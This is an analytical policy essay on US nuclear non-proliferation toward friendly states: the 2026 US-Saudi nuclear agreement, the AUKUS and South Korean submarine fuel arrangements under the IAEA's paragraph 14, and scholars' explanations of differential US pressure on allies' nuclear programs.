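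President Joe Biden's administration offered Riyadh a formal security guarantee and a civil nuclear program if it established relations with Israel, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group. In September 2023 officials were reportedly considering an American-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, so the idea predates the 2026 agreement. Hamas attacked Israel the next month, and the wars that followed ended the administration's effort.

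The Emirates had accepted American terms partly because they were in a hurry, but Riyadh could wait. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) observes that cheap solar power and new gas fields had made reactors less urgent for the kingdom, and that it could also turn to South Korea, France, China or Russia.

In November 2025 Donald Trump and the crown prince announced that the nuclear negotiations were complete. American companies would be the kingdom's "partners of choice", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025). That month the administration also sent Congress the report that the 2019 law required before it could submit an agreement without an Additional Protocol. Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally in January 2026, the status Bush had given Pakistan in 2004.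 In the war with Iran that followed, Iran and the groups it backs launched more than 1,200 missile and rocket attacks on Saudi Arabia between February and May, by one research group's count. *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (Gavito, 2026) describes the agreement as part of an effort to shore up relations with Gulf states that the war had damaged.

### The route to an enrichment plant

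Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on July 20, 2026, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it two days later. It runs for 30 years, and either government can end it with a year's notice. Controls on anything already supplied would continue after it ends.

| | Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Up to 5%, and later up to 20%, if Washington consents after joint studies |
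| Reprocessing | Renounced | Needs American approval for fuel under the agreement |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Not required |
| Inspections beyond full-scope safeguards | Throughout the country | At sites used for cooperation with the United States |

Once the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable and which technology might suit it. The study must also consider proliferation risks. The governments then discuss transferring the technology. Uranium supplied by the United States or made with American-supplied equipment "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", but only to 5%. Enrichment up to 20% would require another study, on the more highly enriched fuel that some new reactor designs use.

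Riyadh has therefore not obtained a right to use American technology for enrichment. Washington could refuse even after a favourable study, and American law would have required its consent to enrich American uranium anyway. But refusing would be awkward after both governments had spent two years planning a plant. Saudi Arabia could also gain some knowledge before any decision, because Trump's letter to Congress, summarised in i24NEWS's *'The Kingdom strongly supports the non-proliferation of weapons'*, permits transfers of sensitive nuclear technology to support the study, though not of the secret information that the law calls restricted data.

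In July Trump said, "There will be no enrichment of material!" *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), a memorandum by the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC, quotes him and points out that the agreement contains no such ban. Trump's statement is accurate only in that the agreement does not yet approve any enrichment.

The 5% limit would restrict what the plant produces more than what it could produce, because most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches 5%. If its operators rearranged it, a plant large enough to fuel both planned reactors could make enough 90% enriched uranium for several dozen bombs a year.

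One proposed safeguard is a "black box", an enrichment plant that Americans would build and operate without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. European centrifuges already run at a plant in New Mexico under a similar arrangement. But the United States already had enrichment technology and nuclear weapons, so nobody feared that it would seize the plant to acquire either. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, even in a black box. Critics ask what would happen if a Saudi government nationalised the plant or if Iran attacked it.

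The black box may also never be built. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), published by FDD, a research institute that strongly opposes Iranian enrichment, notes that the agreement contains no terms for one. It is unclear whose centrifuges the Americans would install, because the United States has little enrichment capacity and a ban on Russian reactor fuel will take full effect after 2028.

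The United States also has less control over enrichment that doesn't use its technology. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. The Emirates would risk losing American cooperation if they did the same.

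These details may be in two side letters that the administration classified. One of them reportedly also covers the preference for American suppliers. In September several Democratic senators and the Republicans John Kennedy and Rand Paul asked the administration to release the letters, and it refused. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who has read them, said there was no reason to keep them secret. Until the letters are public, outsiders cannot tell how firmly Riyadh has agreed to wait ten years, or whether it has agreed to a black box.

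### Inspections at covered sites

The two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out. The IAEA's board must approve the agreement before any nuclear cooperation begins. Saudi Arabia would have to declare each building used for the cooperation and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. Inspectors could visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there, and take environmental samples.

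The bilateral agreement's notice periods match those in the standard Additional Protocol, but the protocol also lets inspectors investigate suspicions elsewhere in the country. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question unanswered, the agreement provides only for consultations with the IAEA. The agreement apparently would not cover uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia did by itself.

The administration's own proliferation assessment notes that Saudi officials denied reports of a uranium-processing plant built with Chinese help and declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near Al Uyaynah. These reports may be wrong, but the new agreement would do little to help inspectors find out. The assessment acknowledges that the Additional Protocol would give the IAEA more confidence that Saudi Arabia had no undeclared nuclear work.

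Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has nevertheless called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to WPXI. His view is evidence that inspectors could detect diversion from an American-built plant. It is less reassuring about a secret plant, because inspectors would have no new right to look for one.

The agreement may also conflict with a rule that Washington promoted. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, since 2011, exporters should sell enrichment technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", with other suitable safeguards that the IAEA helps to apply. The administration could argue that the bilateral agreement qualifies. But "pending" implies that the protocol will follow, and Saudi Arabia has not promised to adopt it.

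### Russian competition and the war with Iran

The administration's legal argument is sound but narrow. The State Department says the agreement contains all the terms required by law (The Star, *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says*, 2026), and section 123 does not require the gold standard.

Rubio, now secretary of state, argues that the agreement keeps China and Russia from building the Saudi program. The concern is serious because a reactor ties its buyer to the supplier for decades, and Russia has used such ties for political influence, as RUSI's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* explains. American participation also gives Washington inspections and consent rights that it would not get from a Russian sale.

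That is a better argument for selling reactors than for offering enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and FDD finds no public evidence that either offered it. Russia's state company prefers to sell fuel with its reactors, and a Saudi enrichment plant would make that harder. The administration might reply that Riyadh would not have given American companies preference without a path to enrichment. The long stalemate supports that view, though the terms of the preference remain secret.

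The business is not guaranteed either. According to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, the plan is to build AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, which would benefit Westinghouse, which has two Canadian owners. But the agreement lets the two governments add other suppliers if both agree. Bush's officials also predicted reactor sales to India, but no American company has sold a reactor there since that deal was completed in 2008. Merkley and other Democrats have asked whether Trump's family might profit from Saudi nuclear contracts. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

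Critics who seldom agree on the Middle East also say the agreement undermines American policy toward Iran. Trump has proposed that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, while a Saudi enrichment plant could win approval after two. Senator John Cornyn of Texas calls the comparison a "false equivalency" because he believes Iran is determined to build a bomb. The two countries do have different records, since Iran hid enrichment work from inspectors and Saudi Arabia is not known to have done any. But the crown prince has linked his own choice about building a bomb to Iran's. If Iran keeps the ability to make one, the United States may have helped Saudi Arabia gain it too.

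The administration's assessment calls the crown prince's remarks "concerning" but also cites later Saudi pledges to keep the program peaceful. The Cato Institute cites a September 2026 American intelligence assessment that Riyadh has not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. Cato also warns that Washington would feel obliged to defend American-built plants, and that Riyadh could threaten further nuclear advances to extract more concessions.

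### The vote in Congress

Trump sent the agreement to Congress on August 24, starting the 90-day review. On October 15 Merkley and Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval (Common Dreams, *Democratic Senators Aim to Block Trump Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had called for a gold-standard agreement in November 2025, but a year later he was assuring hesitant Republicans that the weaker safeguards were sufficient.

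At the beginning of December the Senate had not yet voted on the resolution. WPXI reported that the vote could come on December 3 or the following week, and aides from both parties expected it to be close. Kennedy said it "doesn't make sense to me" to stop one Middle Eastern country from getting a weapon and encourage another. If the Senate passed the resolution, the Republican House would also have to pass it, and Trump could veto it.

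The agreement can take effect after December 14 if Congress has not blocked it, but Merkley said the two governments still had to exchange several documents first. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Merkley and Markey plan to keep trying to stop the agreement or add conditions. Congress attached such conditions to the Chinese agreement in 1985 and held up exports for more than 12 years, but it did so in a resolution approving the agreement, which the President wanted. Trump has no similar reason to sign new limits on Saudi Arabia, so Democrats would probably have to attach them to a spending or defence bill that he was reluctant to veto.

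### The demand about Israel

On July 23, the day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel in 2020. The agreement contains no such condition. An official had told The Times of Israel this when the agreement was signed (*Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*), and Trump submitted it to Congress a month later without adding the condition.

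Trump could still enforce the demand by delaying the final exchange of documents, or later by withholding export licences or consent to enrichment. But he has given up Biden's stronger position, which made nuclear cooperation part of a single package that required Riyadh to recognise Israel. Saudi Arabia has not publicly answered the demand. It has long insisted on a path to a Palestinian state, which Israel rejects, so applying Trump's condition strictly would probably leave the agreement unused.

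### Whether the Emirates could ask for the same

In 2015, after Obama accepted limited enrichment in Iran, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the Emirates no longer felt bound by its promise not to enrich. The equal-terms clause did not apply, because it covers American nuclear cooperation agreements and the Iran deal was not one.

It would apply to the Saudi agreement once that agreement takes effect. A conditional path to enrichment is plainly more favourable than a ban. Washington could object that Riyadh has so far received only a study, but the Emirates could then ask for one too, and the United States would have little basis for refusing to discuss it. The minute also entitles the Emirates to details of any better terms given to a neighbour, as far as American law and commitments to that neighbour allow, which could lead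 to a dispute over the classified letters.

However, the clause guarantees only consultations. Any amendment would need American agreement and a new review in Congress, and the Emirates would have to change its 2009 law, which bans enrichment and reprocessing. Its Additional Protocol is a separate agreement with the IAEA and would stay in force. The Emirates runs its four reactors on imported fuel, so it has no pressing need to enrich. It may prefer to ask for something else in return for keeping its promise.

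## Submarine reactors and enrichment for Australia and South Korea, 2021–2026

Saudi Arabia sought American help with a civil nuclear program, but Australia and South Korea, both treaty allies, have sought nuclear fuel for submarines, a military use that an ordinary 123 agreement forbids. In September 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact. In late 2025 President Donald Trump approved South Korea's plan to build its own. Neither country's submarines would carry nuclear weapons, but inspectors would be unable to reach their fuel for long periods.

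### Paragraph 14

IAEA inspectors track nuclear material by counting and measuring it and by monitoring it with seals and cameras. They can't do this aboard a submarine that stays at sea for months, and navies keep their reactor designs secret. The fuel in the newest American and British submarines lasts about as long as the submarine, so inspectors might wait three decades for a chance to measure it.

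The NPT leaves room for submarine reactors, which are military but not explosive, because it bans nuclear explosives and requires safeguards only on peaceful activities. The drafters of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement therefore wrote a procedure for non-explosive military uses, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. Rauf (2025) says in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that Italy and West Germany were instrumental in getting it included.

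Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA text, a state must tell the agency about the military activity and make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives. Safeguards then stop, but "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". The state must also report the quantity and composition of the material it has withdrawn. It needs an arrangement with the IAEA on matters such as timing and reporting, but the agency's consent "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

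The IAEA can therefore negotiate over the terms but cannot forbid the submarine. The text does not specify when fuel enters "such an activity". If that happens only when a navy loads it into a reactor, inspectors can still visit the factory that makes it. A broader reading could exempt the factory too. The paragraph also does not specify whether the IAEA's director general or its Board of Governors gives the agency's consent. Canada might have been the first country to settle these points, but in 1989 it dropped a plan to buy nuclear submarines, mainly because of the cost.

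### What Australia would receive

Before AUKUS, the United States had shared its submarine reactor technology only with Britain, under their 1958 agreement. Australia plans to buy at least three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and then build a new British-designed class at home. The plan would eventually replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones.

American and British naval reactors run on uranium enriched to more than 90%. Australia would receive this fuel inside complete, welded reactor units that need no refuelling. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel for the program. To make a bomb, Australia would have to cut open a reactor, remove the fuel and process it chemically in a plant it does not have. That would be slow and hard to hide, and it would put a submarine out of service.

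The amount of uranium is nonetheless large. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly what a country needs for one bomb, is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The size of a submarine core is secret, but in 2021 Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University estimated that six to twelve submarines would need three to six tons of fuel, or about 500 kg each. At 93% enrichment, one core would contain

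$$\frac{500 \times 0.93}{25} \approx 19$$

significant quantities, and eight cores would contain about 150.

### Whether AUKUS breaks the treaty

China's ambassador to the IAEA, Li Song, has argued that the AUKUS pact defeats the purpose of the NPT and is a double standard. In September 2026 Britain replied for the three partners that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). The partners argue that the NPT allows transfers of nuclear material at any enrichment level if the material is not for weapons and the transfer respects the relevant safeguards obligations.

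The partners have the better legal case. The treaty forbids giving other countries nuclear weapons or helping them make any, and its safeguards rule for exports refers to material for peaceful purposes. It does not prohibit a nuclear power from handing over tons of weapons-grade uranium, though China can say that the drafters did not expect this. Li also describes AUKUS as the first project of its kind between a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one. Moscow leased nuclear submarines to India in 1988 and 2012, but India is outside the NPT and has nuclear weapons.

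Indonesia was more cautious, warning in a paper for the 2022 NPT review conference that naval programs using highly enriched uranium increased the risk of proliferation. It asked members to address the gap in safeguards. These concerns can be valid even if AUKUS is legal.

### Whether it sets a precedent

Independent critics mostly worry about which countries will use paragraph 14 next. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) says the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programs will together exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and the safeguards system.

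Iran already makes a similar claim. It says it needs its enriched uranium, including the 60% material, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). Iran told the IAEA in 2018, before AUKUS, that it planned to develop naval propulsion. But Washington will find the claim harder to dismiss while it is supplying even more highly enriched fuel to an ally. American officials can answer that Australia has a clean record and Iran has kept inspectors away from bombed sites, though Paragraph 14 does not make good conduct a condition.

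The damage will depend on the terms Australia accepts. In *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, the partners promised that the IAEA would be able to confirm that Australia had not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear work. If the arrangement achieves this, other countries would find it harder to ask for less verification. But the partners also rejected a "one size fits all" model, so they could demand stricter terms from a country they trusted less.

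### Brazil's submarine

Brazil is a useful test of equal treatment because it has been working on a nuclear submarine since the late 1970s and is neither an American ally nor an adversary. France is helping with the hull and other non-nuclear parts, while Brazil is developing the reactor and enriching the fuel on its own.

| | Australia | South Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Weapons-grade uranium | Uranium enriched to 20% or less | Low-enriched uranium |
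| Reactor | Arrives sealed from abroad | Built at home | Built at home |
| Source of the fuel | The United States and Britain | Made at home from imported enriched uranium | Enriched and made at home |
| Enrichment plant | None | None, but Seoul wants one | Yes |
| Additional Protocol | Yes | Yes | No |

Article 13 of the safeguards agreement that Brazil shares with Argentina calls for "special procedures" for naval fuel. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna welcomed Brazil's talks with the IAEA and said that every member is entitled to hold such talks in confidence. So far, then, the AUKUS partners have defended the same procedure for Brazil as for themselves.

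When the IAEA proposes terms, Washington will face a harder test of whether it treats Australia and Brazil alike. Australia's fuel could be used in weapons without further enrichment but is difficult to reach. Brazil's fuel is less dangerous in itself, but Brazil has plants that could enrich it further and has no Additional Protocol. Washington could reasonably ask for more inspection of Brazil's plants, but it would be favouring its ally if it let Australia keep reactor secrets that it would not let Brazil keep. China also distinguishes between the two countries, because it objects to transfers from nuclear-armed states and Brazil makes its own fuel.

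### AUKUS in late 2026

Australia had still not completed its paragraph 14 arrangement by November 2026. According to *Agenda item 11* (2026), from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, Australian and IAEA officials had discussed the new nuclear facilities in March, and inspectors had taken environmental samples in Australia. The AUKUS propulsion agreement, in force since January 2025, bars Britain and the United States from delivering any nuclear material before the arrangement is in place. The director general will send the finished text to the board for "appropriate action", which could mean a vote to approve it or something weaker.

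American and British submarines are due to begin rotating through a base in Western Australia in 2027. The sale of Virginia-class submarines to Australia is less certain, because American shipyards were completing only a little over one a year in 2025, about half the rate needed to supply both navies, and a 2023 law requires the President to certify that the sale would not weaken the American fleet. The limits on Australia's use of the reactors are therefore part of a deal that the United States could still leave for its own military reasons.

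In November 2026, an independent inquiry without government authority urged Australia to end the submarine plan. Its commissioners, who included a former defence chief, thought the delivery schedule was "most likely" unachievable, according to Xinhua's *Inquiry urges Australian gov’t to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026).

### South Korea's agreement of 2015

South Korea has less freedom with civil nuclear fuel than Japan, which has had advance American consent to reprocess since 1988. Seoul complained in 1975 that it was treated less favorably than Japan, shortly before Washington made it cancel a French reprocessing plant. Its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States allows some research on used fuel, but it still needs American consent to reprocess that fuel or to enrich American uranium. The agreement set up a joint commission to discuss enrichment below 20%, but did not promise American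 consent. South Korea had also renounced enrichment and reprocessing plants in a 1992 joint declaration with North Korea, which the North later violated.

South Korea has a better economic case for enrichment than Saudi Arabia does. It has more than two dozen power reactors, buys part of their fuel from Russia, and is running out of room to store used fuel.

### The announcements of autumn 2025

On October 29, 2025, President Lee Jae Myung asked Trump for submarine fuel at a summit in South Korea. Trump announced his approval the next day and said the submarine would be built in Philadelphia, but Seoul wants to build it in South Korea. In a joint fact sheet in November, the United States confirmed the approval and promised to help find fuel, but the fact sheet did not name a shipyard.

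The fact sheet also said that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025). Any such work must be consistent with the 2015 agreement and American law. Seoul therefore did not obtain consent to build a plant, but Washington, which had previously agreed only to discuss the matter, now supported the outcome Seoul wanted.

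Trump wanted South Korean money and shipbuilding skill in return. The summit produced a trade deal that included $150 billion for American shipbuilding. Delays in that deal held up talks on the nuclear permissions that Washington had already announced. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea to announce nuclear-powered submarine road map soon* attributes the delay in the talks partly to American anger over Seoul's treatment of the online retailer Coupang after a data breach.

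### What has been agreed since

In May 2026 Seoul published a plan for submarines with low-enriched fuel, to enter service after the late 2030s, and the navy was considering at least four. American and South Korean officials met in Seoul on June 2 and 3 and separated talks on the submarines from talks on civil fuel. South Korea's foreign ministry said its request for enrichment and reprocessing was "purely for civilian and commercial purposes", according to Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. At the end of October the two governments had not scheduled a second round, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

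The United States has consented to a South Korean submarine fuelled by uranium enriched to less than 20%, but nobody has promised to supply the uranium. In *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, Bahk (2026) reports that the South Korean government wants a separate military agreement under section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act. The country's defence procurement agency nevertheless approved the acquisition strategy on November 6, with work to begin in 2027.

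In September, Seoul formally asked the IAEA for talks on a paragraph 14 arrangement, and the first technical meeting took place on October 8. The director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in April that he wanted an "ironclad guarantee" against diversion (Reuters' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026)). In November, he said in his first report on the program that he was satisfied with South Korea's cooperation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* quotes a South Korean official as saying that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the IAEA talks went badly.

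At the board meeting on November 18, Li said that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. The United States answered that the IAEA already had authority to negotiate with Seoul, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. South Korea's plan will be harder to monitor than Australia's in one respect, because workers in South Korea will turn imported uranium into fuel and inspectors will have to account for loose material as well as finished reactors.

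### The debate about a South Korean bomb

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea could acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew. That April he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's NPT commitments and Biden offered it a larger part in planning for nuclear war. Polls have often found that about 70% of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, though support can fall sharply when pollsters mention sanctions or the withdrawal of American troops.

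President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, opposes building a nuclear bomb. Supporters of a bomb remain active, and Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned in 2026 that their rhetoric could complicate the submarine talks (Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

### Restraint or a shorter path

The submarines alone would probably help keep South Korea from building a bomb. They would give it a prestigious weapon against North Korean submarines and leave it dependent on a foreign supplier for the fuel. Deciding to build a bomb would endanger both the submarine project and the American alliance. Of 42 American experts interviewed for CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, 14 saw the deal as a way to relieve pressure for a bomb, while nine warned of proliferation.

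This leverage would weaken as the submarines entered service. Seoul plans "long-cycle operation" to limit refuelling, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines* (2026), so the fleet might keep running for years after a supplier stopped deliveries. South Korea also has submarine-launched ballistic missiles with conventional warheads. If it ever built nuclear warheads, it would already have much of the technology for hiding them at sea.

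An enrichment plant would bring South Korea closer to a bomb than the submarines would. About 130 kg of uranium enriched to 20% contains enough uranium-235 for one bomb, and enriching it further to weapons grade takes roughly 520 SWU. A plant that could refuel one large power reactor does about 120,000 SWU a year, so it could do this in under two days, excluding the time to convert the fuel and rearrange the centrifuges. A stock of naval fuel outside normal safeguards would therefore be far more worrying in a country with such a plant. Reprocessing would also allow South Korea to separate plutonium for a bomb.

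Seoul has said it will import enriched uranium for the submarines, so it does not need a domestic enrichment plant to build them. It could also secure more fuel for its power reactors without one. In August 2025 South Korean companies agreed to explore investing in an enrichment plant in Ohio. Such an investment would reduce South Korea's dependence on Russian fuel but would not give it the equality with Japan it has sought since the 1970s.

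## Why friends were treated differently: the scholars' explanations

In 1975 the Ford administration pressed one ally, South Korea, to give up a plant for separating plutonium and offered another, France, more help with nuclear missiles. Scholars disagree about why Washington treated such cases differently, partly because some are explaining what American presidents wanted, while others are explaining why only some governments gave in to American pressure.

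### A policy for friend and foe

Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that slowing, halting and reversing the spread of nuclear weapons has been an independent aim of American policy since the nuclear age began. He says Washington's tools included treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive attacks, and that it used them on "friend and foe alike". In his account, the United States acted out of self-interest, because a friend's bomb could threaten both its safety from nuclear attack and its freedom to act abroad.

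Gavin's best evidence is the American pressure on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan not to build nuclear weapons. All three stood on the front line against communist states, so a government that cared only about containing communism might have welcomed their bombs. France is the hardest case for him to explain, because Nixon and Ford helped to improve its nuclear force. Gavin's idea is also very broad. If a promise of protection and a bombing raid both count as inhibition, the theory fits almost any American response to a nuclear program, and it can't explain why the United States would promise to protect one country and bomb another.

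Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth, explains why the United States came to apply its policy to friends as well as adversaries. In *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders and colleagues review, he argues that the Chinese test of 1964 and the Indian test of 1974 made American officials more afraid that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own. Washington can let a few friends arm and still stop everyone else only if those friends' bombs have little effect on their neighbours. Otherwise each exception leads to more, and Washington has to either oppose all new nuclear powers or live with many. The Gilpatric committee reasoned this way in 1965 when it rejected an Indian or Japanese bomb.

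Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, doubts that the chain reaction was ever that strong. The United States stopped most other countries from getting the bomb even after the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India had it. In an earlier article on the aftermath of the Chinese test, Miller had argued that Washington saw the danger and worked to prevent it, and that this was largely why only India followed China. But if American pressure was that effective, it might also have worked after Washington had let a few chosen friends arm. The timing also counts against Miller's argument, because the Kennedy administration had already set up the arms control agency, put electronic locks on American weapons in Europe and negotiated a partial test ban before China's test.

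Coe and Jane Vaynman offer another explanation, which they call collusion. If the United States had let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same. Neither would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence over countries that no longer needed protection. The two rivals therefore did better by opposing the spread of nuclear weapons, even to their own friends.

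South Africa is good evidence of collusion between Washington and Moscow. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the site, Western governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the test. Israel is harder to explain this way. If the superpowers were colluding, Moscow should have felt free to arm an Arab state with nuclear weapons once Nixon had accepted Israel's bomb, but it did not. Israel's silence about its weapons may have made Soviet restraint easier. Collusion also cannot explain American policy after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

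### Containment and the fallback to silence

Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian, thinks scholars such as Gavin give too much weight to continuity and too little to the exceptions. In the collection by Maddux and Macdonald, he writes that when the two aims conflicted, Cold War strategy "clearly trumped the non-proliferation one". He argues that concern with proliferation grew because the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity with the United States. Once each could destroy the other, both wanted to stabilise Europe, and Moscow especially wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. Taliaferro applies a similar argument to individual partners. He expects Washington to accommodate them when a Soviet threat in their region seems close and to press them when it seems distant.

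Pakistan is the best evidence that containment explains the difference in treatment, because little else changed when American policy did. Carter cut off aid in 1979 and offered it again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, although Pakistan still had its enrichment plant and American law still barred the aid.

South Korea is hard for the theory to explain, since Washington threatened it within months of the fall of Saigon. A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that the pressure did little harm to containment because Seoul had no other protector, but that would still mean Washington had a second aim that it considered worth a quarrel with a frontline ally.

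In their study of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, Or Rabinowitz and Miller find that once prevention had failed, American officials tried to keep the bomb hidden by discouraging tests, declarations and transfers. This explains why Congress made a test so much harder to excuse than enrichment. Hal Brands credits the policy with some success, especially in South Africa. The explanation fits India less well, since India tested in 1998 despite the threat of sanctions. Israel and Pakistan also had their own reasons to stay quiet, so Washington was not solely responsible for their silence.

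### How leverage works

None of these theories fully explains why South Korea gave up its plant and Pakistan kept its own. Gene Gerzhoy's 2015 study of West Germany in *International Security* comes closer. He argues that a threatened ally may doubt America's promise of protection and want a bomb, contrary to many scholars' assumption that a protected ally doesn't need one. In his account, West Germany held back because it could not defend itself alone and American officials made their protection conditional on its restraint.

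He makes a strong case that West Germany depended on the United States, since it faced the Soviet army and had hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil. It is harder to separate the effect of the American threat from the other reasons for West German restraint. Brands similarly asks how much of West German and South Korean restraint came from the American promise of protection and how much from the soldiers who made it believable.

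Gerzhoy's argument can be extended to other kinds of help. Let $L$ be what a government would lose if Washington withdrew its help, and $s$ the share of that loss that other suppliers could replace. The government thinks Washington will punish it with probability $p$ if it continues its program, and with probability $q$ even if it stops. If the completed bomb is worth $V$ to it after costs, it should stop when

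$$(p-q)(1-s)L > V.$$

Suppose a friendly government expects an 80% chance of punishment if it continues and none if it stops, and could replace a tenth of the loss, $L$, elsewhere. Stopping then reduces its expected loss by 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of $L$. An adversary might expect a 90% chance of punishment if it continues and a 60% chance if it stops, and be able to replace half the loss. Stopping then reduces its expected loss by only 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of $L$, and its $L$ is probably smaller.

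These numbers are invented, but the terms correspond to real differences between cases:

- South Korea had a large $L$ and few alternatives once Canada and France cooperated with Washington.
- India could turn to the Soviet Union and later to French fuel, so its $s$ was high.
- Israel had reason to think $p$ was low because an arms embargo would have caused a political fight in the United States, and Pakistan had reason to think so during the Afghan war.

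The stage of the program also matters. Early on, a bomb is years away and may never work, so $V$ is small. A nearly finished bomb is worth more, and a government that has one may need less protection, which reduces $L$. A threat to withdraw troops raises both $L$ and $V$, so it can either discourage or encourage the program.

Adversaries are hard to coerce partly because they fear being punished even after they comply. The Center for a New American Security (2019) says Washington has become unable to offer meaningful relief to countries that give up weapons programs. Iraq, for example, disarmed but remained under sanctions and was later invaded. Friends usually have less reason to fear punishment after they comply, because Washington wants the relationship to continue.

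American power over friends can also decline. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that nuclear energy programs make countries more technically capable of building bombs but also more vulnerable to sanctions, which could cripple their power supply. As the American nuclear industry shrinks, more of those countries buy from other suppliers, and Washington has less to withhold. Bell et al. (2023) add that bipartisan agreement made Washington's deals credible over the long term. Without that agreement, foreign governments have more reason to doubt American threats and promises.

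### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions has deterred governments from starting nuclear programs. Since the late 1970s, when American law made that threat credible, leaders who depend on the United States have tended not to begin. Those who go ahead are mostly insulated from American pressure, so sanctions against them usually fail. Miller therefore considers the poor record of imposed sanctions misleading, because it leaves out the governments that never started.

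The distortion could be large. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea when Congress passes a sanctions law. The other five start programs, and sanctions stop one of them. Someone who studies only the cases where sanctions were imposed will find a success rate of 20%, although the law stopped 16 of the 20 governments, or 80%.

Miller tests the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, measuring vulnerability by a country's economic and security dependence on the United States. He also uses a new data set of American sanctions episodes and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The statistics support his prediction that dependent countries became less likely to seek the bomb. Brown University's article *Nicholas Miller* reports a high correlation between dependence and abstaining. It also reports that nearly a dozen countries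 started programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple did so afterwards, a fall from about one every two years to about one every 17, counting up to 2014. Sanctions account for only some of that decline.

South Korea and Taiwan depended heavily on Washington when they started their nuclear weapons programs, but both started before the sanctions laws of 1976 and 1977, so the two case studies do not contradict Miller. His doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, argues that a credible threat can stop an existing program if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Such a government initially set $p$ too low in the inequality above and then had to raise it. An insulated government that expected sanctions from the beginning has no reason to revise its estimate when they arrive.

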